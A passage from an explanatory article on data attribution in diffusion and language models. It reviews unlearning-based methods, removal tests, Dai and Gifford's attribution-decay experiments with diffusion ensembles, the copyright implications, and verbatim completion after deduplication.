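Even retraining a model gave low scores, because retraining is noisy. EK-FAC's scores were fairly close to this practical maximum on ArtBench, but only about half of it on CIFAR-10.

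The table shows each gradient method's score with its best damping, which a user could find only by retraining many models. With default damping on CIFAR-2, EK-FAC still scored 0.262, while neither TRAK method exceeded 0.013, which makes EK-FAC much more practical when damping can't be tuned. In removal tests, removing the images that EK-FAC ranked highest generally changed the loss most, but the differences between methods were often no larger than the standard errors.

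Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found that the gradient of the loss predicted changes in the lower bound better than the gradient of the lower bound itself, with an LDS of 0.271 compared with 0.136 on CIFAR-2. Similarly, errors at high noise levels were good proxies for changes at lower levels, sometimes better than the errors at those lower levels. The formula also predicted too often that removing a group of images would reduce the loss, when removal usually increased it.

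Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, for large enough training sets, the log-probability of a generated image barely changed whichever half of the data they removed. More accurate estimates of influence on this probability would therefore also be small. The researchers recommend influence functions for exploring a model's behaviour and curating its data, but think uses that need accurate numbers, such as copyright cases, require further work.

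### Unlearning the generated image

In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) use unlearning to avoid computing a gradient for every training image. They make the model forget the generated image, then check which training images it reconstructs less well. Making the model forget each training image in turn, to see which removal most damages the generated image, would require a separate adjustment for each of perhaps 100,000 images.

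The reversal is reasonable because, when the influence formula measures the loss, swapping the training gradient and the query gradient leaves the estimate unchanged. For small adjustments, forgetting the query should therefore affect a training image about as much as forgetting that image affects the query.

Simply raising the loss on the query would damage the whole model. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise

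$$-L(q, \theta) + \frac{N}{2}(\theta - \theta_0)^\top F (\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original parameters and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, approximates how strongly the training data constrain each parameter. They keep only the diagonal of $F$, so it needs one number per parameter. The penalty discourages changes that would raise the loss on the training set as a whole. Each unlearning step is

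$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla L(q, \theta),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. A training image's score is the resulting rise in its loss, $L(z, \theta_{\text{unlearned}}) - L(z, \theta_0)$. In some cases a single step is enough.

For the bell curve fitted to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, unlearning the output 1 with $\alpha = 1$ moves the mean from 4 to 4.6. The losses at 0, 1, 2 and 3 rise by 2.58, 1.98, 1.38 and 0.78, and the loss at 14 falls by 5.82. The exact leave-one-out influences of the five points on the output 1 are 3.50, 2.53, 1.63, 0.78 and −4.38, so both methods rank the points in the same order. Unlearning the output 4 fails, as the influence formula did, because the gradient of the loss there is zero.

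Wang and colleagues got the best results by changing only the key and value weights in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. They also applied the method to parts of an image. In a generated picture of a motorcycle and a stop sign, unlearning each object separately identified different training images as influential.

### Removing the top-ranked images

Wang and colleagues tested these rankings on a model trained on the 118,287 captioned photographs of MSCOCO. For each of 110 generated images, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked training images and trained a new model from scratch each time, for a total of 330 models per attribution method. They chose this test over the LDS because the LDS adds up individual scores, and neither unlearning nor similarity scores are meant to be additive.

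Researchers measured a retrained model's loss on the original generated image, then generated a picture from the same prompt and starting noise to see how much it had changed. Comparing the pictures relies on seed consistency, the tendency of separately trained diffusion models to turn the same noise into similar pictures if their training data are the same. Without it, every retrained model would give a different picture and the comparison would be meaningless.

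In the table, DINO is a network trained on unlabelled pictures. Wang and colleagues used it to find the training images most similar to the output. Losses are in thousandths, and pixel differences are mean squared errors in hundredths.

| Method | Rise in loss, 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed | Pixel difference, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
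| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 6.1 |

Removing random images raised the loss by 3.5, whether 500 or 4,000 were removed. This is probably because the original model generated the query image, so any other model fits it slightly worse. Only the rise above 3.5 is therefore attributable to the choice of images. For images selected by unlearning, this excess was 2.1 when 500 were removed (0.42% of the data) and 6.3 when 4,000 were removed (3.4%).

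Unlearning's lead over D-TRAK in loss was at most 0.2, with standard errors between 0.16 and 0.33, and D-TRAK changed the pixels more. On a third measure, CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures, the two methods and DINO performed about equally. Without the penalty, the images unlearning chose had no more effect than random ones.

This experiment is good evidence that the removed groups had a causal effect on the outputs. It doesn't show which images within a group were responsible, or whether a smaller group would have had the same effect. Ranking images one at a time can also miss sets of near-duplicates.

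### Measuring every image with the same noise

Serrà and colleagues developed a more controlled version of unlearning, called MUCS. Instead of a penalty based on the Fisher matrix, they continue training a copy of the model on its original data while raising its loss on the query:

$$L_{\text{training data}} - \lambda \min\big(L(q), L_{\text{null}}\big).$$

$L_{\text{null}}$ is the loss of an untrained network, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The minimum prevents the copy from becoming much worse than an untrained network on the query. Unlearning stops when the query's loss reaches 95% of $L_{\text{null}}$.

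MUCS scores each training image by the change in its loss relative to the size of that loss:

$$\frac{L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}}{|L_{\text{after}}| + |L_{\text{before}}| + 0.001}.$$

A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. Serrà and colleagues average this score over 100 pairs of a noise level and a random draw, using the same pairs for every training image and for both models. When they used different noise for each measurement, results on MSCOCO fell by 19%, the largest drop in their tests of individual components. Random noise can evidently change the loss more than unlearning does.

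Their removal test processes 20 generated images at a time. For each one, the attribution method selects the 2% of the training set it ranks highest. They remove all the selected training images together, retrain the model once, and regenerate the 20 images from the same starting noise. Six runs give 120 regenerated images. They report the result as an AUC, the chance that an image regenerated after targeted removal is less similar to its original than one regenerated after random removal. An AUC of 0.5 means targeted removal does no better than random removal, and 1 means the two are perfectly separated.

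The table gives the AUC averaged over four measures of image similarity, and the time per query on one graphics processor. DAS, the method from *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), is related to D-TRAK and is designed to estimate changes in the network's predictions rather than in its loss.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MSCOCO | Minutes per query, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 | 0.3 |
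| DINO similarity | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 | 0.2 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 | 101.1 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 113.9 |
| Original unlearning method | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 87.9 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 | 56.5 |

MUCS had the highest average on all three datasets and was faster than the other methods that use the model itself. It took 22.8 minutes per query on CIFAR-10 and 24.2 minutes on ArtBench-10. Its lead on MSCOCO is less certain because few of the differences there were statistically significant.

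The original unlearning method did barely better than chance, although it had matched D-TRAK in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Serrà and colleagues tuned its settings only on CIFAR-10 and used a different network design, so they may have adapted the method poorly. The top 2% of images it ranked for any two queries also overlapped by 26% to 40%, compared with 3% to 4% for MUCS. The method was apparently finding images that unlearning damages easily, whatever the query.

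Combining the 20 removals saves computation but weakens the causal conclusion. The top 2% is 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and about 2,400 for MSCOCO, and random selection for 20 queries removes about a third of the training set. When one query's picture changes, the cause may be the images removed for the other 19 queries. The test can therefore show that a ranking is useful, but not that any particular image, or even a query's own top 2%, was necessary.

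### Measuring the learned score

Liu and colleagues returned to gradients but changed the quantity they measure. During generation, the sampler follows what diffusion researchers call the score, the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. The network's output determines this direction. Their method, TID (Training-data Influence via score Discrepancy), defines a training image's influence as the average squared change in the score after its removal:

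$$\tau(z \to q) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma, \varepsilon}\big[\lVert s_\theta(q_{\sigma,\varepsilon}) - s_{\theta \setminus z}(q_{\sigma,\varepsilon}) \rVert^2\big].$$

Here $q_{\sigma,\varepsilon}$ is the generated image with noise of strength $\sigma$ added, and the two scores come from models trained with and without $z$. Comparing scores is closer to the generation process than measuring a change in loss, but it still uses only noisy versions of the finished image. The retrained model might produce different intermediate images from the start of generation.

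To avoid retraining, Liu and colleagues use a straight-line approximation, add up the network's outputs to get a single number, and take the gradient $g$ of that sum. After several simplifications, the estimate becomes

$$\tau(z \to q) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\varepsilon}\big[\big(g(q)^\top G^{-1} g(z)\big)^2\big],$$

where $G$ is a curvature matrix, again approximated layer by layer. Squaring makes every result positive or zero, so TID can't distinguish a training image that supports an output from one that works against it.

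TID's weighting of noise levels also departs from its definition. In the type of diffusion model Liu and colleagues used, converting squared differences in the network's output into differences in the score requires a weight of $1/\sigma^4$. The noise strength $\sigma$ runs from 0.002 to 80, so these weights vary by a factor of more than $10^{18}$. Liu and colleagues drop the weights and scale the gradients to a common size, which gives each noise level a similar influence on the ranking.

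They checked these choices on CIFAR-10 with the same type of removal test as MUCS. TID had an average AUC of 0.835. Keeping the original gradient sizes reduced the AUC to 0.783, and using different noise for the query and the training images reduced it to 0.758. Differentiating the true denoising loss gave 0.757, compared with 0.814 for D-TRAK's squared output. All versions used the same kind of curvature estimate, so D-TRAK's surprising advantage doesn't come only from how replacing the loss with the squared output affects the curvature matrix.

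| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE, the fast version | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TID did better than MUCS on two datasets and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. The standard errors were between 0.009 and 0.027, so the CIFAR-10 difference could be due to chance. The methods removed different amounts of data because their selections for the 20 queries overlapped to different degrees. On ArtBench-10, CLIP similarity removed 20.7% of the training set, TID 28.5% and random selection 33.2%. Random selection removed the most data but changed the pictures least, so the amount removed can't explain why the other methods did better than random, though it may explain some of the differences among those methods.

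TID has to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of queries, because storing them at 32 noise levels would take about a petabyte even for CIFAR-10. TIDE avoids this by training a small network to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. The network represents each image by 768 numbers at each noise level, and TIDE ranks training images by the similarity of these numbers. Preparing TIDE took 3.8 to 10 hours on one GPU. It could then attribute an image in milliseconds, faster than the model could generate it. Its rankings correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89, but each TIDE network works only for the model and dataset it was trained on.

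### Unlearning generated text

Unlearning also works with language models. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start with a generated passage and make two copies of the model. They train one to forget the passage and the other to fit it better, taking ten steps in each direction with the Fisher correction. Their method, DABGO, ranks each training text by the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies:

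$$|L(z, \theta_{\text{fitted}}) - L(z, \theta_{\text{unlearned}})|.$$

Berdoz and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia abstracts (230 million tokens) and on books from Project Gutenberg (2 million tokens). They evaluated DABGO mainly with a version of the tail-patch test, in which they took one training step on the top-ranked texts and measured the relative change in the generated passage's probability, whether up or down. With the top ten Wikipedia texts, the average change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for the keyword search BM25 and 9% for random texts. With only the top text, BM25 did better than DABGO, with a change of 159% compared with 134%.

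On the Gutenberg books, where the aim was to trace style, DABGO's top 20 texts changed the probability by 471%, compared with 259% for Gecko, which searches for texts with similar meanings. Gecko did better for several shorter lists of texts. TrackStar scored close to random in both settings, but Berdoz and colleagues left out its query-specific curvature correction.

Like the original tail-patch test, this version measures a text's effect only on the finished model. It also uses the absolute change, so a text gets credit even for making the passage less likely. A removal test addressed these problems more directly. Retraining without DABGO's top 20, 50 or 100 texts raised the loss more than retraining without the other methods' top texts, but the test covered only four generated passages.

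### Searching for similar images

Searching for similar images with pretrained features takes far less compute than methods based on gradients or unlearning, and on some datasets it works nearly as well. Serrà and colleagues found that DINO needed about 12 seconds per MSCOCO query and had a slightly higher AUC than D-TRAK and DAS, which each took over an hour and a half. Wang and colleagues found that removing the 4,000 images DINO ranked highest raised the loss more than removing the 4,000 TRAK ranked highest. On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, however, CLIP and DINO did clearly worse than the gradient methods.

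Similarity search can pass a removal test without identifying the influence of individual images. For example, deleting thousands of skateboarding photographs is likely to change a generated picture of a skateboarder, even if no single photograph had much effect. Dai and Gifford's experiments show that similarity becomes a less reliable sign of influence as training sets grow.

Plausible top results don't show that an attribution method has found the causes of an output. Liu and colleagues compared rankings for a generated skateboarding scene, and all the methods ranked skateboarding scenes highest, although their results in removal tests differed.

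Some published tests nevertheless count this kind of match as a success. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then attributed the shape and colour of red triangles, which were not in the training set. Their main measure is the share of top-ranked training images that have the relevant shape or colour, and their method averaged 93% for the top ten. This shows that the method can separate shape from colour, but the measure counts any red circle as a correct source for the colour, even if removing that circle from the training set would not change the output.

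Adding similarity measures to a causal method can improve attribution on one dataset and worsen it on another. Combining MUCS with DINO, CLIP and caption similarity raised the average AUC on MSCOCO from 0.757 to 0.801, but the same kind of combination lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.897 to 0.713.

### Models customised on known exemplars

Retraining a large commercial image model for each query is impractical, so researchers have also created outputs with known sources. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Wang, Efros and colleagues customised a large pretrained model by training it further on one or a few chosen images, called exemplars. The customised model's outputs depend on the exemplars by construction, and an attribution method has to find the exemplars among many other images.

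Wang and colleagues used this benchmark to test unlearning on versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated 20 pictures with each of ten models customised on objects and ten customised on artists' styles, then searched for the exemplars in a set that included 100,000 web images. Unlearning did about as well on objects as CLIP and DINO features tuned for the benchmark, and much better on artists' styles. The tuned features sometimes matched the object in a picture when the exemplars had supplied the style. D-TRAK came second on styles but did worse on objects.

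The benchmark tests for a real causal connection in a model too large to retrain repeatedly, but the connection is unusually strong, because a few images used alone in a separate training stage affect a model much more than they would among millions of others. The benchmark also counts only these exemplars as correct answers, although the original training data affects the output too.

The tuned features' success on exemplars carried over poorly to ordinary training images. On MSCOCO, removing the 4,000 images ranked highest by the tuned CLIP features raised the loss by 0.0069, compared with 0.0064 for the untuned features. For DINO, the rise was 0.0081 with or without tuning.

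## Removing one image, person or artist from a diffusion model

Tests that remove hundreds or thousands of images at once can't show whether any single image, person or artist was necessary for an output. In an August 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, Dai and Gifford found that removing any one such unit from the training data changes a generated image less as the training set grows, a trend they call attribution decay.

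### Deleting a unit without retraining

To avoid retraining a model for every unit, Dai and Gifford built diffusion ensembles, from which they could delete a unit exactly. A diffusion ensemble consists of several diffusion models, each trained separately on a different part of the data. At every denoising step, each model estimates the noise in the picture, and the ensemble averages these estimates. To delete a unit, they switch off every model that trained on it and average the estimates of the rest. Influence functions and unlearning only approximate the effect of deleting a unit.

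The difficulty is deleting one unit without also deleting others. The table shows a solution for six units and four components, with each unit used to train two components.

| Unit | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

To delete A, we switch off components 1 and 2. Component 3 was trained on B, D and F, and component 4 on C, E and F, so the other five units still contribute. The same is true whichever unit we delete, because no two units have the same pair of components.

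With $n$ components and each unit in half of them, there are $\binom{n}{n/2}$ different combinations. This is 6 for four components, 252 for ten and 705,432 for 22. Each extra component roughly doubles the total, so the number of components needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. Thirty-three components would be enough for a billion images. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 22 or 24 components, each trained on about half the data, for its main ensembles.

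Deleting a unit unbalances the remaining data. After A is deleted, two components have trained on F but only one on each of B, C, D and E. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023) proves that keeping the data balanced after every deletion would require at least as many components as units, which would remove the advantage over retraining.

### The counterfactual radius

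Let $y$ be an image from the full ensemble, and let $y_{-i}$ be the image that the ensemble generates from the same prompt and random noise after the deletion of unit $i$. The counterfactual radius of $y$ is the largest change that any single deletion causes:

$$\text{CR}(y) = \max_i \, d(y, y_{-i}).$$

The distance $d$ can compare the two images pixel by pixel, or compare their content using features from a network such as OpenCLIP. If the radius is small, the image would have looked much the same with any single unit removed.

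The bell curve fitted to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 generates a value by adding random noise to its mean of 4. With the noise held fixed, leaving out 14 moves the output by 2.5, and leaving out any other point moves it by at most 1, so every output has a radius of 2.5. Repeating each of the five values a hundred times in the training data gives the same model, but leaving out a single 14 then moves the output by only 0.02.

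### How the radius changes with the size of the training set

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, small photographs, faces and art. The unit removed was a single image in 16 ensembles, every picture of one person in six, and every work by one artist in two. They generated 25 to 100 images with each ensemble and averaged their radii.

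The average radius followed an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in the size of the training set divided the radius by the same factor. The fit was good for pixel distance ($R^2 = 0.85$) and looser for semantic distance ($R^2 = 0.59$). The decline is more convincing because the radius is a maximum, which should tend to increase by chance when there are more units. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the changes also fell, although the lower percentiles fell less.

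The radii were significantly smaller at the largest training set size than at the smallest for all three types of unit. The evidence is weakest for artists, because it comes from only two ensembles, trained on different kinds of picture. One was trained on 1,336 artworks from MetFaces, a collection of faces cropped from works of art, and the other on 50,000 works from ArtBench. Some of the difference in radius could come from the subject matter.

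The 2024 version also found a weaker trend on some measures of similarity. With features from DINOv2, a successor to DINO, the slope was not significantly different from zero ($p = 0.06$). In the 2026 study, Dai and Gifford report that the decay holds for DINOv2 and for LPIPS, a measure of perceived similarity, as well as for the two main distances.

### Checks on other explanations

The 1,282 conventionally trained models, each of which had all the data or lacked one digit image, provide a check without ensembles. The radii were significantly smaller with 1,024 training images than with 256. This shows that switching off components doesn't cause the decay, at least for small sets of digits.

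A single image is also a smaller share of a larger training set, which alone could explain the decay. Dai and Gifford therefore divided the digits at random into 96 units and varied the number of images in each. Deleting one unit always removed about 1% of the data, or roughly three images from the smallest training set and 85 from the largest. The radius still fell as the training set grew. But because the units were random, this doesn't show that removing 1% of the data would matter as little if the removed images had something in common.

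Most of the ensembles trained for a similar number of steps, so those with less data saw each image more often, which could have made them depend more on individual images. To test this, Dai and Gifford trained one ensemble on 10,627 celebrity faces and another on 162,770, with the same number of passes over the data. The larger training set again gave smaller radii.

The decay also appeared in ensembles that generate a requested digit and in ensembles trained on 712 to 162,770 images to generate faces from text prompts. The text-prompted ensembles are the closest to a commercial image generator, but even the largest had less than a five-thousandth as much training data as the biggest commercial models.

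### Images that no deletion changed

Two images with continuous pixel values will almost certainly differ at least slightly, so Dai and Gifford also trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 images it generated, 14 (0.4%) had a radius of exactly zero, meaning that no deletion changed a single pixel.

Dai and Gifford described this experiment in more detail in 2024. They had divided 59,984 digits at random into 190 units of about 316 each and assigned each unit to two of 20 components. The 14 images therefore survived the removal of whole groups of digits. However, each deletion switched off only a tenth of the components, compared with half in the main experiments. Some changes in the components' estimates may also have been too small to turn a black pixel white.

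The experiment shows that completely unattributable images exist, but not that they are common. The claim that outputs are "often" unattributable relies on counting a small enough change as no change, and Dai and Gifford don't set a general threshold. In 2024 they extrapolated their trend to 100 million images, over 600 times as many as in their largest experiment, and predicted changes too small to notice.

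### How often the nearest match is wrong

Dai and Gifford also measured how often nearest-neighbour matching fails. For each generated image, they found the most similar training image, deleted the unit containing it and generated the image again. If the new image's nearest match was still in the deleted unit, the original match must have been wrong.

Let $p_1$ be the share of cases in which this happened. Some matches will change merely because half the components are gone, so they also deleted a random unrelated unit and measured the share of matches that stayed the same, $p_2$. The false attribution rate is

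$$\text{FAR} = \frac{p_1}{p_2},$$

with a maximum of 1. If 60% of matches survive the deletion of the matched unit and 80% survive a random deletion, the rate is 0.75. The formula assumes that whether the match was correct is roughly independent of whether the other effects of a deletion would change it.

The rate rose with the size of the training set, almost steadily across long series of ensembles trained on digits and clothing. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated the picture that hardly changed without Thomas Jones's work. Another, trained on only 1,336, generated a picture whose nearest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Deleting all of Campin's work changed that picture considerably.

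Dai and Gifford also ranked every deletion by how much it changed the output. In small training sets, deleting the nearest match usually ranked high, but its rank became closer to random as the sets grew. These tests concern only nearest-neighbour matching. A better attribution method could still find the unit with the largest effect, though if the radius is small, even that unit has little effect.

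### Does an ensemble represent a single large model?

The ensembles produced images of roughly the same quality as 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data. They did relatively worse with small training sets, where their images were often blurry, and relatively better with large ones. But they might still depend on their training data differently than ordinary models do.

In the closest comparison, from the 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford trained 385 ordinary models on 384 digits, one with all the images and each of the others with a different image replaced by a black square. For each of 1,024 generated images, they listed the eight training images with the largest effect and the eight that looked most similar. The two lists shared at least one image in 283 cases with retraining and 272 with a 16-component ensemble, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The lists from the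 two methods therefore overlapped with the lists of similar images about equally often, but the methods could still select different images as the most influential. *Kaptur*, a publication about the image industry, overstates the evidence in *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* by saying that the 1,282 models confirmed that switching off components gives the same answer as retraining.

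Switching off half the components can also change an image for reasons unrelated to the deleted unit. In an early test with seven components, Dai and Gifford found that deleting all examples of the digit in a generated image changed the digit shown in 93% of cases. Deleting the examples of a different digit still changed it in 43% of cases, perhaps partly because only four components remained. The false attribution rate corrects for such effects, but the counterfactual radius doesn't, so the radius probably overstates the influence of single units. If so, a small radius is stronger evidence that no unit mattered, and the power law partly reflects how closely the components agree.

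Averaging may introduce the opposite error when a model memorises. Only half the components have trained on any given picture. If they have memorised it, the other half will pull the average away from a copy, so an ensemble could produce fewer near-copies than a single model trained on the same data. Small training sets produced blurry images, as we would expect if the components had memorised different pictures.

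The deletions may also be incomplete, despite being called "exact". In the 2024 version, the ensembles trained on art used pictures compressed by the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Dai and Gifford note that this autoencoder had trained on a vast dataset that might include some of the same pictures. Switching off components of the ensemble doesn't remove anything the autoencoder learned from those pictures. For faces, they also trained their own autoencoder on separate images, which avoids the problem.

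### Small effects can add up

Many units can have a large effect together even if each has a small effect alone. In the bell curve with a hundred copies of each value, leaving out one 14 moves the output by 0.02, but leaving out all hundred 14s moves it by 2.5.

Dai and Gifford say that their result concerns single units and doesn't rule out attribution to larger groups. They use this distinction to explain why new attribution methods keep succeeding in group removal tests even though single images have so little influence.

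The choice of group mattered more than its size in an experiment with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns a path from noise to an image. In *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) trained models on 28,000 celebrity faces and compared images generated from the same noise. The table gives the images' average similarity on a face-recognition measure.

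| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same data, different training seeds | 0.80 |
| Full data and a selected half | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Two halves with no images in common | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Full data and data without faces classified as male | 0.76 |
| Full data and data without faces classified as female | 0.58 |
| Random pairs of images | 0.37 |

Removing half the data changed the generated faces about as much as retraining with a different seed. Removing all the faces classified as male took away only a third of the data but had a slightly larger average effect. The change was concentrated in the images that would have shown men, while most of the others stayed similar. An output can therefore depend heavily on a category of training images without depending on any single image in it.

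### Rankings that change with the seed

Removing groups of images instead of single images doesn't guarantee a stable answer. In *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026) divided the same faces into 12 clusters of similar images. They trained models without each cluster, using five seeds each time, and recorded which cluster's removal changed each of 512 generated images most.

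Models trained with different seeds agreed on the most influential cluster only 25% of the time, compared with 8.3% expected by chance. The correlation between their full rankings was about 0.15. So even when thousands of faces were removed, which cluster ranked as most influential depended largely on the randomness of training.

Averaging the effects over the five seeds raised the share of cases in which the most influential cluster was also the one most similar to the image, as measured by DINOv2 features, from 32% with one seed to 52%. Even then, removing a random cluster changed an image about four-fifths as much as removing the most influential one, so much of the change probably came from retraining itself or from losing any large part of the data. A ranking of single images would be even harder to reproduce, because their effects are much smaller.

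### The redundancy conjecture

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because training sets are redundant. Many images contain the features that matter for an output, so the others can compensate when one is removed. In a small training set, a feature may appear in only one image, so removing that image has a visible effect.

Earlier work supports a stronger version of this idea. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of models on sets of faces with no images in common. With up to 100 images each, the models reproduced their own training images. With 100,000 each, the two models in a pair generated nearly identical new faces from the same noise. At that size, replacing the entire training set with different images from the same source hardly changed the outputs.

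If redundancy is the cause, removing duplicates, which developers usually do to reduce memorisation, could also make outputs easier to attribute by strengthening the link between an output and the remaining images. Dai and Gifford did not test this. The effect may be modest, since Kadkhodaie and colleagues had already filtered out duplicates and their models still converged. Even without duplicates, photographs of a hundred thousand different faces have much in common.

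The amount of training also matters, so a large training set may not be enough. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, a 2025 study of overtrained diffusion models, two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces at first generated nearly identical images. With further training, they produced more and more copies of their own training images. The fixed-passes check shows that repetition doesn't explain all the decay, but not what would happen if a developer trained on a large collection for much longer.

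### Near-copies and duplicated works

Attribution decay describes an average, so rare outputs can still depend on particular images. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that models trained on about a billion images produce near-copies around one time in a million. To avoid these, they suggest measuring the radius of each output and generating again until the radius is small enough.

This would require developers to build their generators as ensembles. In 2023, Dai and Gifford estimated that training and generation could then take 10 to 50 times as many resources. Checking the images is also slow, because generating the full set of alternatives for one image could take a few days with 50,000 units. A straight-line approximation, based on how the image responds to small changes in each component's weight, took about two hours for a batch of 12 to 16 images. But it can evidently rank images quite differently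 from exact deletion. In the test on 384 digits, the approximation's top eight included at least one of the eight most similar images 838 times out of 1,024, compared with 272 for exact deletion.

A small radius also doesn't guarantee that an output is original. If the units are single images, a close copy of a famous painting would count as unattributable if the training set contained many copies of it, just as a widely repeated legal notice has almost no counterfactual memorisation. *Kaptur* makes the related point that ablation removes a file, but the work survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions.

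Grouping every picture by an artist into one unit helps only if the group is complete. In *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai whether a model could produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* after all Hockney's work had been removed. Dai called this speculative but said the model could if traces of the painting remained in the data. Such traces might include parodies or photographs that show the painting. The radius would then show that Hockney's own files were unnecessary, even though the output still derived from the painting.

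### What unattributability could mean in court

Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability could appear to refute a claim of access, one of the elements used to establish copyright infringement. A developer could argue that the model would have generated nearly the same picture without access to the claimant's work. Dai told Yavuz that, if training on people's data is infringement, then doing more of it makes the output less infringing.

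Gifford goes further in MIT's article, calling the models creative and saying that the finding raises questions about fair use, compensation for authors and whether outputs can have their own copyright. He also argues that companies need to adopt methods like his team's to show that they aren't producing derivatives of individual works.

The experiments support only part of this argument. A company that trained on a painting had access to it, even if a particular output didn't depend on it. The radius also doesn't show whether copying the painting into the training set was lawful. Outputs that depend on thousands of artists together still depend on artists' work, although it would be difficult to divide payment among the artists by individual influence.

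James Grimmelmann, drawing a narrower conclusion, expects attribution to fail for the models that matter most and says that courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying. Some claims may not need attribution. *Kaptur* cites the 2025 case *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which Judge Chhabria wrote that harm from large numbers of competing generated works would often decide whether training was fair use. Another judge had rejected a similar argument two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

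Dai and Gifford have not tested their result on language models, which are the subject of many of the most prominent copyright cases. They expect attribution decay in other kinds of model because redundancy is a property of the data. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Grosse and colleagues found that most single documents had little influence, which is consistent with this expectation, but neither group measured how that influence changes as the training set grows.

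## Passages a model still completes after every copy is removed

Dai and Gifford suspect that single images matter little because other images in the training set contain much the same information. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of redundancy directly for text in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They identified passages that a language model had memorised, deleted every exact copy from its training data and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of those passages word for word.

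### What counts as a copy

Removing every copy of a passage requires a definition of a copy. The usual definitions rely on n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Liu and colleagues count a passage as a member of the training data if at least one of its n-grams appears there. With words as tokens, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on a mat" share a run of four but no run of five. If a training set contains only the second sentence, the first counts as a member when $n$ is 4 but not when $n$ is 5.

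Developers use similar rules to check whether test questions have leaked into their training data. Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of eight tokens, and GPT-4's looked for shared runs of 50 characters.

### Removal and retraining

Liu and colleagues trained language models of four sizes on the same 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, had it continue by always picking the most probable token, and listed the cases in which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages, and the largest completed 175,813.

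They then moved a 50-token window through the training data and deleted the text inside it whenever that text shared an $n$-gram with any passage on the model's list. With $n = 50$, this removes only exact copies of a whole passage, while smaller values also remove partial matches. Finally, they trained a new model of the same size on the remaining text. The table shows the share of listed passages that the new models still completed.

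| Shortest match removed | Training tokens kept | 304M parameters | 774M | 1.6B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 99.95% | 47.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Strengthening the filter from 50 tokens to 20 deleted only another 0.6% of the data but eliminated four-fifths of the 1.6-billion-parameter model's remaining completions. Most of the passages the model still completed after the exact filter must therefore have depended on text that partly matched them. The five-token filter's results are harder to interpret because it deleted almost a third of the training data. The new models may have completed fewer passages partly because they had less text to learn from.

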